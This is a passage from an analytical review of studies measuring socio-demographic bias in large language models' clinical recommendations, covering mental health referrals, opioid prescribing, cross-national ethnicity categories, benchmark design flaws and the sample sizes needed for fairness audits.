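The detailed effect sizes below come from the preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which describes a smaller version of the experiment. That version had 500 synthetic cases, 23 labels and 432,000 answers, so its figures won't exactly match the published ones. It tested one proprietary model, GPT-4o, and eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families.

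Another LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case had a slot for the patient, as in "A 45-year-old {patient} with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box". A control version gave no personal characteristic. The other versions filled the slot with a label, and the labels included:

- **Race and ethnicity:** Black, Asian, Arab, Middle Eastern, Native American or Indigenous
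- **Income and work:** high-income, middle-income, low-income, unemployed, student
- **Housing:** unhoused
- **Gender identity:** transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary
- **Sexual orientation:** heterosexual, gay or lesbian, bisexual

The list of 32 labels that the team later reused for GPT-5 also includes labels for people with more than one of these characteristics. In the preprint, the models answered four questions about every version of each case.

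| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Triage | Non-urgent; urgent |
| Further testing | None; basic tests such as blood tests; basic imaging such as an X-ray; advanced imaging such as CT or MRI |
| Treatment | Outpatient; observation; ward; intensive care |
| Mental health assessment | Not indicated; indicated |

### Mental health assessments and advanced imaging

The labels changed the mental health answers far more than the others. For each model and question, Omar and colleagues calculated a bias score, the average absolute gap between the labelled patients and the control. Across models, the score ranged from 0.7% to 2.3% for triage, 0.3% to 1.2% for testing, 1.0% to 2.4% for treatment and 2.2% to 25.0% for mental health.

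The first three ranges are hard to tell from random variation, because an average of absolute gaps is above zero even when the labels have no effect. The team ran each prompt only once. If about 9% of answers differ between identical runs, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found for a clinical agent, 500 cases would produce an average gap of about one percentage point without any bias. In the preprint, the team also compared 23 labels with the control for nine models and four questions, which makes 828 tests at the 5% level. Up to 41 of these could look significant by chance. The mental health gaps are too large for either problem to explain. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the main differences in the published version survived correction for the number of tests.

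The percentages in the preprint understate some of the mental health gaps. Omar and colleagues report that Qwen-2-72B's score for bisexual patients was 0.528 higher than the control's, a 36.4% increase. The control's score must therefore have been 1.45, so the team must have scored "not indicated" as 1 and "indicated" as 2. On that scale, the model recommended a mental health assessment for about 45% of unlabelled patients and about 98% of bisexual ones. The same arithmetic gives inconsistent results for GPT-4o. Its figures for unhoused patients imply that it flagged 15% of control patients, while its figures for transgender men imply 44%, so at least one set of figures is wrong.

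Across all nine models, the labels bisexual, gay or lesbian, unhoused, transgender man and transgender woman raised the rate of these recommendations by between 2.5 and 32 percentage points. According to the review, the published rate for LGBTQIA+ subgroups was six to seven times that of "other groups". A ratio that large is possible only if the comparison rate is below about 17%, so it can't describe a model such as Qwen-2-72B, which flagged almost half of the unlabelled patients in the preprint. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases, it recommended an assessment for every case with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, regardless of symptoms, compared with 41% to 73% of cases with similar labels for GPT-4o.

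In one case, a man or woman hurt their back lifting a box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as bisexual, gay or lesbian, non-binary, transgender or heterosexual, but none of those models did so for the control. Two physicians saw no clinical reason for an assessment. The label "heterosexual" had this effect in four of the five examples shown in the preprint, so any mention of sexuality seems to affect some models. But the models recommended an assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

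The models ordered more advanced testing for high-income patients than for the control, and less for low-income patients. The gap was largest with Qwen-2-72B, where the high-income label raised the testing score by 0.22 on a scale with one point between levels. This is equivalent to moving 22 of every 100 patients up one level, for example from an X-ray to a CT scan. For the smaller Qwen model, the equivalent was about 9 in 100. Mount Sinai reports the same pattern for the published version.

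Omar and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reconsider 40 mental health recommendations that it had made for a labelled patient but not for the control. It cited the patient's identity as a reason in 30 of them and withdrew 20 of those (67%). It withdrew only 4 of the 10 that did not mention identity. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* gives the 67% figure as evidence that prompting reduces bias. But LLMs often change their answers when questioned, and the team did not challenge any recommendations for unlabelled patients, so some of the reversals may have nothing to do with bias. Bhansali (2025) tested simple prompt changes against socio-economic bias and found that some disparities remained and that the effect depended on the model.

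### What an audit by race and gender would have reported

The table lists the labels that differed significantly from the control when Omar and colleagues analysed all nine models together.

| Decision | Race and ethnicity labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | More urgent: Black, Native American | More urgent: unhoused, transgender men and women |
| Further testing | None | More: high-income. Less: low-income |
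| Treatment | More admission: Arab, Black, Middle Eastern | More admission: unhoused, transgender men and women. Less: middle-income, students |
| Mental health | None | More: bisexual, gay or lesbian, unhoused, transgender men and women |

An audit by race would have found that the models treated Black and Native American patients as slightly more urgent, by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, and admitted some groups more often, but it would have found no differences in testing or mental health. A developer could have truthfully claimed that no racial group differed from the control by more than about two points on triage, even though some models sent nearly every bisexual patient for a mental health assessment. Adding a male/female comparison would not have revealed the missing results, since none of them depends on it.

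An audit of hospital records by race can detect part of an income gap. But a vignette that describes someone only as a "Black patient" doesn't include income, so the test detects an income effect only if the model infers the patient's income from race.

The preprint did not analyse overlapping identities, and later studies by the same group analysed only some combinations. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, used 33 labels and a control. Judging by the reported percentages, seven of the 34 versions described Black patients and seven described White patients, but only one described an Asian patient, one a Hispanic patient and one a Native American patient. The results can therefore show how a model treats unhoused Black patients, but not unhoused Asian or Hispanic patients.

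### Opioids for unhoused and low-income patients

The clearest evidence on combinations of demographic labels is about pain treatment. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,000 pain cases, half of them cancer pain, with 33 demographic labels and an unlabelled control. The models rated pain almost the same across groups but recommended different treatment. The table gives the odds of an opioid recommendation for non-cancer pain, relative to the unlabelled patient.

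| Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.73 |
| Unhoused, no race stated | 1.64 |
| White and unhoused | 1.61 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | 1.31 |
| White and gay or lesbian | 1.21 |
| Low-income | 0.78 |
| Middle-income | 0.72 |

Being unhoused accounts for nearly all of the first result, and being Black adds little. The models also recommended more opioids for unhoused patients and fewer for low-income patients, so a test that merged the two into one group called "low socio-economic status" might have found no difference from the control.

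The odds ratios make the differences look larger than they are. The models recommended opioids for 37.7% of unlabelled patients and 41.0% of those labelled Black and unhoused, a gap of about three points and an odds ratio of only 1.15. The figure of 1.73 measures the shift for a given case and model, and many cases are so clear that even a large shift in the odds doesn't change the recommendation.

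The models also rated unhoused patients as riskier, with an average risk score of 4.27 against 2.84 for the control. The score combined the chances of addiction, drug-seeking and not following instructions. A doctor who believed it would be more careful with opioids, but the models prescribed them more often to unhoused patients. Low-income patients also had higher risk scores but were prescribed fewer opioids, so no single rule about risk explains both results.

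Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Shows No Racial or Sex Differences in Opioid Recommendations* describes a test of 40 pain cases, each written with six racial categories and two sexes, for 480 versions. The test found no differences in opioid recommendations, much as Young and Matthews did for race and sex. It did not vary housing, so it could not have detected an effect of housing, and it was too small to rule out a three-point gap by race.

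### Other follow-ups, including small and opposite effects

Levartovsky and colleagues tested ten models on 100 digestive cases. They asked the models whether the disorder was functional (without visible disease), whether the patient needed tests or an endoscopy, and whether to refer the patient to mental health services. The answers on referral again varied most. Compared with the control, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for patients who were Black and unhoused, 1.50 times for Black transgender women, 1.49 times for low-income patients and 1.48 times for unemployed patients.

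Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, found the reverse. Twelve models judged 100 dizziness cases, ten times for each label, which measures random variation much better than a single run. The models referred unhoused patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than the control, Black unhoused patients 9.1 points less often and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. Low-income patients got brain scans 4 points more often, whereas they got less testing in the emergency cases.

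This reversal makes it hard to call these models biased towards or against a group in general. The direction of the gap depends on the complaint, the wording of the question and perhaps the models chosen. If a hospital corrected its triage assistant by telling it to make fewer mental health referrals for unhoused patients, the change could make things worse for those who come in dizzy. Tessler and colleagues also found that the gaps shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, so they might be smaller with a full medical record than with a short vignette.

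A separate team at Wuhan University, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), studied nursing care plans in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*. They had GPT-4 write 9,600 plans for one scene, in which a heart patient insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They generated 100 plans for each of the 96 combinations of sex, age (four bands), residence (urban or rural), income (three levels) and education (two levels). This design can separate the effect of income from that of education or residence.

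Most of the differences were modest. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, and plans for less educated patients were 10% more likely to involve the family. Age made a larger difference, with plans for older patients 62% more likely to involve the family. Two experienced cardiology nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.47. Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 higher on completeness and 0.09 lower on safety, so neither group clearly got the better plan. The study used only one scene, but it is the only one of these follow-ups in which experts rated the care itself.

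In a smaller test of a newer consumer tool, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 cases in January 2026. They used 16 conditions that varied race, gender, barriers to care and whether somebody had played the symptoms down. The barriers included lack of insurance or transport, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In clearly urgent cases, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough for 14.3% of patients who mentioned a barrier and 17.0% of those who didn't. Race and gender each made a difference of 2.7 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the results for barriers were compatible with anything from an eighth to almost twice the odds of the error. In borderline cases, playing the symptoms down shifted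 13.3% of answers, compared with 3.3% without it. The test could therefore detect a ten-point effect, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

### When a label ought to change the answer

Being unhoused is medically relevant. A patient with pneumonia who sleeps outdoors can't rest, keep warm or easily return if the illness gets worse, so a good doctor may admit that patient but discharge a similar one who has a home. The largest admission effect in the preprint was for unhoused patients, whom Phi-3.5-mini moved up the equivalent of one level of care in 23 of every 100 cases. Some of this effect may be sound judgement, but the preprint's test can't show how much, because it compares every patient with the control and assumes that the right answer is the same for both.

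Gender identity can also affect the emergency care a patient needs. Oestrogen treatment raises the risk of blood clots, so a transgender woman who takes it may need a scan sooner if she is suddenly breathless. A transgender man with abdominal pain could be pregnant. But the label "transgender woman" does not show whether a patient takes hormones, and neither the clot risk nor the possibility of pregnancy is a reason to send a patient with back pain for a mental health assessment.

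Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge, and asking a few questions about mood does little harm. But the size of the increase is hard to justify. They worry that a doctor may then mistake a physical illness for a psychological one, or that patients will notice the stereotype and stop trusting the hospital. UCSF CODEX adds in its summary that the published differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

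The income result is the hardest to defend on medical grounds, since a high salary does not make a brain bleed more likely. But more imaging is not always better, because a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to further procedures. The preprint shows that income changed the number of scans the models recommended, but not whether they recommended too many for rich patients or too few for poor ones.

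*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* uses a similar paired design and notes that it can show that the label caused a difference between two answers, but not why the model responded to the label. In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, researchers added race and gender to messages from patients taking HIV drugs. Their best model changed its answer about what was stopping the patient from taking the drugs in 19% of cases. Most of the changes were towards "Social Situation", a category linked to stigma, and the researchers suggest that the model may have been appropriately sensitive. That is plausible for HIV, but a model that infers stigma from race alone is guessing about the individual patient.

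An emergency department version of the test by Chang and colleagues could include an unhoused patient with pneumonia, for whom housing status should matter, and one with a sprained ankle, for whom it mostly shouldn't.

The wording of the labels is also artificial. Few doctors open a note with "a 45-year-old low-income patient", and a model may treat such an unusual detail as a cue. Real notes describe social circumstances indirectly. The synthetic sentences in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* mention a widower afraid of being judged and a food truck owner who sells grilled cheese sandwiches, but don't state either person's income. A model that reacts to "low-income" may not react in the same way, or as strongly, to a note about a patient who missed two appointments because the bus was late.

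### Insurance type and postcode as stand-ins for income

Auditors who want to check the income result on real patients will rarely find income in the patients' records. American hospitals do record how each patient pays and where they live, and researchers often use one of these as a proxy for income.

Hospitals record insurance type for almost everyone because they need it for billing. Having Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, is a fairly good sign of poverty, and so is having no insurance. But states set different income limits for Medicaid, so a patient who has it in one state might be uninsured in another. Medicare covers nearly everyone aged 65 or over, whatever their income, so insurance type is least informative for older patients, who use hospitals most. Those who have both Medicare and Medicaid, though, are usually poor. Private insurance also covers people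 with very different incomes, from warehouse workers to chief executives.

Suppose a system detects illness in 60% of 300 sick low-income patients and 90% of 700 other sick patients, a gap of 30 points. The auditor knows the patients' insurance type but not their income. Of the low-income patients, 200 have Medicaid or no insurance, and so do 50 of the others. The system then detects illness in 66% of the 250 patients with Medicaid or no insurance and 86% of the remaining 750. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 20 points, two-thirds of the real one.

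A postcode (ZIP code) is a weaker indicator of a patient's income. The auditor assigns every patient the average income of their area, although one ZIP code can contain thousands of households, both rich and poor. If 40% of patients from the poorer areas and 15% of those from the richer areas have low incomes, the same 30-point gap shrinks to 7.5 points. That is only slightly more than the 6-point gap that an audit by race showed in the earlier insurance example.

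Insurance and postcode are proxies for income, but each is also useful in itself. Insurance affects whether a patient can get a scan or see a specialist, so a gap between insured and uninsured patients matters even when their incomes are similar. A postcode gives some information about air quality, nearby pharmacies and the distance to a hospital. Researchers who write vignettes don't need a proxy because they can state a patient's income and insurance directly, as *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* did with Chinese models.

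Housing is the hardest of these characteristics to find in a record. The address field may hold a shelter, a relative's home or the hospital itself, and a patient with no address drops out of any analysis by postcode. Staff often leave out diagnosis codes for homelessness, and the patients who have one are likely to be those whose housing was already affecting their care. An auditor who compares coded patients with everyone else therefore includes many unhoused patients in the comparison group.

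## Nationality and ethnicity in tests outside the United States

Most of the tests so far used American patients, exam questions or labels. The labels work badly in many other countries, because a category helps an auditor only if it divides the patients. Under the OMB standard, nearly every patient in Mexico City would count as Hispanic and nearly every patient in Shanghai as Asian, so an audit there would have almost no other patients to compare them with. These categories would not record differences that may matter in those cities, such as speaking an Indigenous language or being Uyghur.

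### One patient in five countries

A woman born in São Paulo, whose grandparents emigrated there from Japan, might hold a Brazilian passport, speak Portuguese and live in London on an expired visa. Her nationality is Brazilian. Her national origin, a term from US law for the countries that a person or their ancestors came from, is both Brazilian and Japanese. Her ethnicity is Japanese, or Japanese Brazilian if she prefers. Her language is Portuguese, and her immigration status is unauthorized.

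Medical AI could make several different errors with a Brazilian migrant in Britain who has Japanese grandparents. Software that transcribes consultations may transcribe her English incorrectly. A model that predicts illness from past care will have few British records for her, and fear of a bill or of the immigration authorities may keep her away from hospital. A diabetes score that ignores ethnicity may underestimate her risk, because people of Asian descent tend to develop diabetes at a lower body weight. A vignette that describes her only as "Brazilian" does not test for any of these errors, and the model may well respond as if she had no Japanese ancestry.

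| Country and scheme | How it would classify her |
|---|---|
| United States, 2024 OMB standard | Asian, then Japanese |
| England and Wales, 2021 census | Asian, then "Any other Asian background" |
| Brazil, census question on colour or race | *Amarela* ("yellow") |
| France, a hospital record | Country of birth: Brazil |
| China, official ethnic groups | None, since the 56 groups are for citizens |

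The same person can be classified differently even within one country. At the Boston hospital that Movva and colleagues studied, a patient could have chosen "Brazilian", and they would have counted her as White.

The British scheme mixes ancestry, colour and nationality, and each person picks one of 19 groups. One of these, "Any other Asian background", combines Filipino, Nepalese and Sri Lankan patients. Many National Health Service records still use the 2001 census codes, which put Chinese patients under "other ethnic groups" and include none for Arab patients.

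Brazil's census offers only five answers to its question on race or colour: white, black, yellow, brown (*parda*) and Indigenous. *Parda* mostly covers people of mixed ancestry and was the most common answer in 2022, chosen by about 45% of the population. A man with one Black and one White parent would probably choose it. In Britain he would tick one of the "mixed" groups, which together make up about 3% of the population of England and Wales, so a British audit would have trouble measuring how well a medical AI works for patients like him.

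Brazilian statistics often combine people who answer "black" with those who answer "brown". Suppose a system detects illness in 70% of sick black patients and 85% of sick brown patients. Brown patients outnumber black patients by more than four to one, so the combined figure is about 82%. A British hospital that took this as the system's sensitivity for Black patients could overestimate it by about 12 percentage points.

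### Han and "minority" patients in three Chinese models

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, published in July 2025, adapted an American test of GPT-4 to China. It tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on five characteristics: sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education (primary school or university), income (low or high) and health insurance (yes or no).

In the first task, the models wrote teaching cases about patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or hepatitis B. The researchers kept 8,289 cases and compared the invented patients with national surveys of people who have each disease. The table shows the share of patients from ethnic minorities. The last column is a simple average, which assumes each model contributed equally.

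| Disease | National surveys | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Diabetes | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Hepatitis B | 11.6% | 27.0% | 1.1% | 0% | 9.4% |

Pooling models can hide errors, just as pooling patients can. For diabetes, the average across models is almost exactly right, and the pooled comparison found no significant distortion by ethnicity. But Qwen wrote nearly three times too many minority patients, and Baichuan wrote none.

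According to the study's summary, the models consistently over-represented men and people with high education and income. This holds for men, who made up 79% of Ernie's patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42% in the surveys. But Ernie over-represented poor and less educated patients for both high blood pressure and diabetes, so the claim doesn't hold for education or income.

The second task used 19 cases in which these characteristics should have had little effect on the diagnosis. Each case had 32 versions, one for every combination of the five characteristics, and each model answered each version 25 times, for 45,600 answers. In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one characteristic significantly moved the correct diagnosis up or down the model's list. Sex did so in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two. No group consistently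 did worse, and minority patients were, if anything, more likely to have the correct diagnosis in the top three.

The pattern was clearer in treatment advice. The models referred uninsured patients to another hospital or clinic 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, mainly because of Qwen. The gap was 1.1 points for minority patients and 0.8 for low-income patients. The researchers suggest that these referrals may amount to refusing treatment. That is plausible in a system where hospitals lose money on people who can't pay, but a referral could also send a patient somewhere cheaper, and the test doesn't show which is happening. Unlike the emergency department models that ordered more scans for rich patients, the Chinese models showed no significant difference in advanced imaging.

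In the third task, the models rated their agreement with statements about patients, such as their honesty or need for pain relief, from 1 to 5. Ratings differed by at least one patient characteristic for 13 of the 22 statements. The models rated minority, low-income and uninsured patients as having less healthy relationships with other people. Many differences were small. For example, average agreement with one statement about pain treatment was 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women.

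The study's main weakness is the label "minority", which covers 55 official groups and about 125 million people, including Zhuang, Hui, Tibetans and Uyghurs, who differ in language, religion and region. A 1.1-point gap in referrals could be an average of no gap for most groups and a large one for Uyghurs. The study also didn't vary household registration (*hukou*), which ties many public services to a person's home district and has no American equivalent.

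*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team in Gansu, China, used American race labels to test seven chatbots, three of them Chinese. The team asked them, in English, which of two 10-year-olds was more likely to become obese. Most of the chatbots chose the Black or Hispanic child more often than the White one. Given a city child and a country child, the Western chatbots more often chose the country child, while the Chinese chatbots more often chose the city child.

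The prompts named no country, so both answers may be reasonable. Obesity is more common among rural children in the United States, whereas in China it has historically been more common in cities. A bias test that marked either answer as the stereotype would be scoring the model's assumption about which country the child lives in. Wang and colleagues left nationality and immigration status out of the descriptions to isolate the effect of race.

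### Fifteen languages in CLINIC

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hausa, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Nepali, Russian, Somali, Spanish, Swahili and Vietnamese. The benchmark has 28,800 items, or 1,920 per language, across 18 tasks, including ones on privacy and fairness. Most of the source texts, including the Somali ones, come from MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations, so the 15 languages do not represent 15 health systems.

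GPT-4o, an LLM, wrote the questions. It drafted each one in English from the English text, then produced the version in the other language with both texts as input.

The nationality task replaces a nationality in a medical sentence with a blank and asks the model to fill it in. Ghosh and colleagues then measure how lopsided the answers are with a statistic called skewness:

g₁ = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

Here m₂ is the average squared distance from the mean and m₃ is the average cubed distance. In this test, higher skewness counts as stronger bias towards a particular nationality. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average skewness. Three models with extra medical training, OpenBioLLM, UltraMedical and MMed-Llama, had the highest, particularly in Hausa, Nepali, Somali and Swahili.

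Skewness is a poor measure of how evenly a model names nationalities. The natural way to apply it is to count how often the model names each nationality and calculate the skewness of the counts. Suppose a model fills 100 blanks using ten nationalities. If it names one of them 91 times and the others once each, the skewness is 2.67. If it names one 19 times and the others nine times each, the skewness is also 2.67, because the formula ignores the size of the differences. A model that names five nationalities 20 times each and never names the other five scores zero, which looks like a perfect score.

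The task also measures what a model predicts about an unnamed person, not how it treats a patient. "Japanese" is a sensible guess for a patient in a Japanese text. The ranking of models is therefore weak evidence that the medical models would give foreign patients worse care.

In a second fairness task, the model is asked who should get scarce care, for instance whether a rich or a poor patient gets the last ventilator. The questions vary nationality among other characteristics, and the score is the share that the model refuses to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 67% in widely used languages and 62% in the four languages with the fewest resources, while MMed-Llama refused 37% and 22%. But the instructions for writing these questions require a one-letter answer, A or B, so a model may lose points for following instructions. The scores also combine nationality with race, income and other characteristics.

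### What GPT-4o's authorship does to the results

Using an LLM to write the items made a test in Hausa and Somali affordable, and it doesn't disqualify the test. Two doctors rated a pilot sample at 3.9 out of 5 on average, where 4 means a minor flaw in wording and 3 means at least one non-critical error. Native speakers' average ratings of the translations ranged from 4.65 for Arabic down to 3.2 for Hindi and 3.1 for Bengali. If a model does worse in Bengali than in Arabic, some of the gap may come from flaws in the translated questions.

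These ratings show that the items look reasonable, which is only part of construct validity. GPT-4o also selected the situations that might reveal a preference for one nationality, so the test may miss prejudices that GPT-4o does not associate with medicine. Ghosh and colleagues kept GPT-4o out of the ranking, but they included the smaller GPT-4o-mini and used GPT-4o to mark many of the answers.

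In CLINIC's gender task, the model fills a blank where a gendered word would normally go, and the score is the share of neutral answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% in English and 2% in Spanish, which lacks a widely used neutral pronoun like "they". It scored 0% in Swahili, although Swahili pronouns don't mark gender. A model that writes ordinary Swahili should do well on this task, so the zero more likely reflects a fault in the items or the scoring than extreme prejudice.

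### Cultural details in a Canadian test

*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) includes a neutral control sentence, which Testoni and Calixto did not have for their orientation and religion labels. The two University of Toronto researchers took 150 questions from MedQA and made versions for three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. One version names the group, another adds a cultural detail (such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque), and a third does both. The control adds only that the patient arrived with a relative and showed identification. A clinician confirmed that the right answer stayed the same.

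The table gives the change in accuracy from the neutral control, in percentage points, averaged over the three groups.

| Model | Group named | Cultural detail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.1 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |

In four of the five models, naming the group alone lowered performance about as much as adding the neutral sentence did. This suggests that distraction explains most of the label's effect here, though this may not hold for orientation labels. Adding both the label and the detail lowered performance further in every model, but it also added more text than the neutral sentence did, so the extra length may explain part of that drop.

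The sample is only 150 questions, so GPT-5.2's 4.2 points amount to about six questions. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁴ in every condition, but GPT-5.2's accuracy with and without a named group differed by at most four questions, too few for any test to give a p-value that low. The paper's bootstrapped intervals are more believable, and they show a significant drop from the combined cues only for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma-4B.

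### French patient records

Auditors can give invented patients any ethnicity, but when they use real records they are limited to what a country lets its hospitals write down. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) used notes from a French university hospital to test whether models link gender to other facts about a patient's life. From 1,700 notes on patients' social history, they kept 958 that mentioned an occupation and at least three social characteristics. They then removed gender cues from the French, for example by changing "infirmière" (a female nurse) to "infirmier/infirmière".

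Nine LLMs guessed each patient's gender from what was left, on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). The bias score is the square root of the average squared distance from 4, positive if the guesses lean male overall and negative if they lean female. A model that always answered 4 would score 0, and one that always answered 6 would score +2. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.25 and the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.65. The three models adapted for medicine scored slightly higher than the general models they were based on.

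Occupation had the most influence. Most models linked manual workers with men (odds ratios from 1.4 to 17.6) and clerical and service employees with women (1.6 to 8.0). They also linked retirement, smoking and drinking with men, and being a student with women. Nine university-educated volunteers tried the same task on 100 of the notes. Five guessed from similar stereotypes, and four mostly gave answers near "uncertain".

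The score overstates how far a model leans towards men. A model that answered 7 for 60 patients and 1 for 40 would score +3, the maximum, although it guessed "female" 40% of the time. The score also doesn't measure whether the guesses were right, and French factory workers are mostly men. The guesses become dangerous if they override the patient's record. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a model suggesting menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male, but their experiment didn't measure how often that happens. It also examined one social characteristic at a time, so it can't show whether, say, being retired and widowed has a combined effect.

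The French notes record origin only as country of birth. French law generally forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as birthplace but may not be based on ethnic or racial origin. A French auditor can therefore compare patients born in Algeria with patients born in France, or patients who need an interpreter with those who don't, but usually can't compare Black and White patients born in Paris. A Black patient born in Martinique, which is part of France, also counts as French-born.

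Suppose 1,000 sick patients are of West African descent, 400 of them born in West Africa and 600 in France. A system detects illness in 70% of them and in 90% of everyone else. An audit by birthplace would show the 70% sensitivity for the 400 immigrants, but it would count the other 600 among, say, 20,000 sick patients born in France, whose overall sensitivity is 89.4%. The hospital might blame language or missing foreign records and hire interpreters, although the system works just as badly for the 600 born in France.

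The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers use sensitive data to correct bias, but this helps little where hospitals never collected the data. A French developer can still test an LLM with a vignette about "a Black patient born in Paris", but French hospitals could not easily use their own records to confirm any difference found in the model's answers.

### Caste and migration

None of the schemes in the first table has a field for caste, the hereditary ranking that still affects marriage, work and access to care in India. An Indian patient in the United States can tick "Asian Indian", but that category doesn't record caste. The best evidence on caste bias in models comes from outside medicine. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives models short passages that hint at a person's group, then asks a question the passage doesn't answer. A fair model replies that it can't tell. A positive score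 means the model tends to pick the person who fits the stereotype.

When the passage did not contain the answer, caste had the highest average score of any characteristic among open models, at 0.60. Scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the passage did contain the answer, scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. Medical notes often leave out why a patient missed an appointment or stopped taking a drug, so a hospital in India would have good reason to run a similar test with clinical cases before relying on one of these models.

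The literature on migrants contains more argument than measurement. *Perspective*, an opinion article on LLMs and drug-resistant infections among migrants, warns that little electronic data exists on how minority patients describe their experiences. It suggests SMOTE, which creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones. SMOTE can enlarge a small group, but it can't represent people who avoided the hospital and so left no record.

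## Audits with too few patients in each group

Even patients who do attend a hospital may be too few to measure once an auditor sorts them into detailed groups. This is the strongest objection to finer categories, and simple arithmetic shows how serious the problem is for a particular group and outcome.

### How many sick patients a group needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know a system's sensitivity in one group. Only the sick patients count. If the true sensitivity is *p* and the group has *n* sick patients, about 95% of measured results will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the truth. Statisticians call this distance the margin of error. For a margin of *d*, the auditor needs

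n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 196 sick patients (3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025). Halving the margin would require four times as many.

Movva and colleagues split Boston emergency records into 26 groups, one of which was 779 visits by Cuban patients. About 6% of all visits had a critical outcome, and at that rate about 47 of the Cuban visits would have had one. With 47 cases, a measured sensitivity of 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, making it compatible with a true value of 75% to 95%. A margin of 5 points would require about 3,300 visits, and half of the 26 groups had fewer than 1,600. The real uncertainty for Cuban patients is larger than 10 points, because only 250 people made the 779 visits and one person's visits tend to be alike.

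The same 779 visits are enough for other questions. About 45% of all visits led to admission. At that rate, there would be about 350 Cuban admissions and a margin of error under 4 points. The margin is smaller for the false positive rate, which depends on the 732 or so visits without a critical outcome. If a score wrongly flags 10% of those, the margin is about 2 points. The smaller margin may be one reason Movva and colleagues found significant differences in false positive rates more often than in false negative rates.

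Comparing two groups takes more patients, because chance affects both figures. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 80% needs about 900 sick patients in each group, or 15,000 visits at the Boston rate. Roy and colleagues estimated by simulation that detecting a 5-point gap takes about 8,000 patients per group. Their table gives only a 73% chance of detection with that many patients, so the figure should be nearer 10,000. The table also lists 1.6 points as the smallest gap 8,000 patients could reveal, which is consistent with the 73% only if that column assumes all 8,000 are sick. An auditor who wrongly assumes this will think a fairness test is far more precise than it is.

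None of the 78 groups in one benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine characteristics. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines how much equally good clinical models disagree about the same patients. In that study, 75% of groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for the test, compared with 31% of groups defined by two and none defined by three. The largest estimated problem was in a group too small to measure well.

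### Finding no gap and ruling one out

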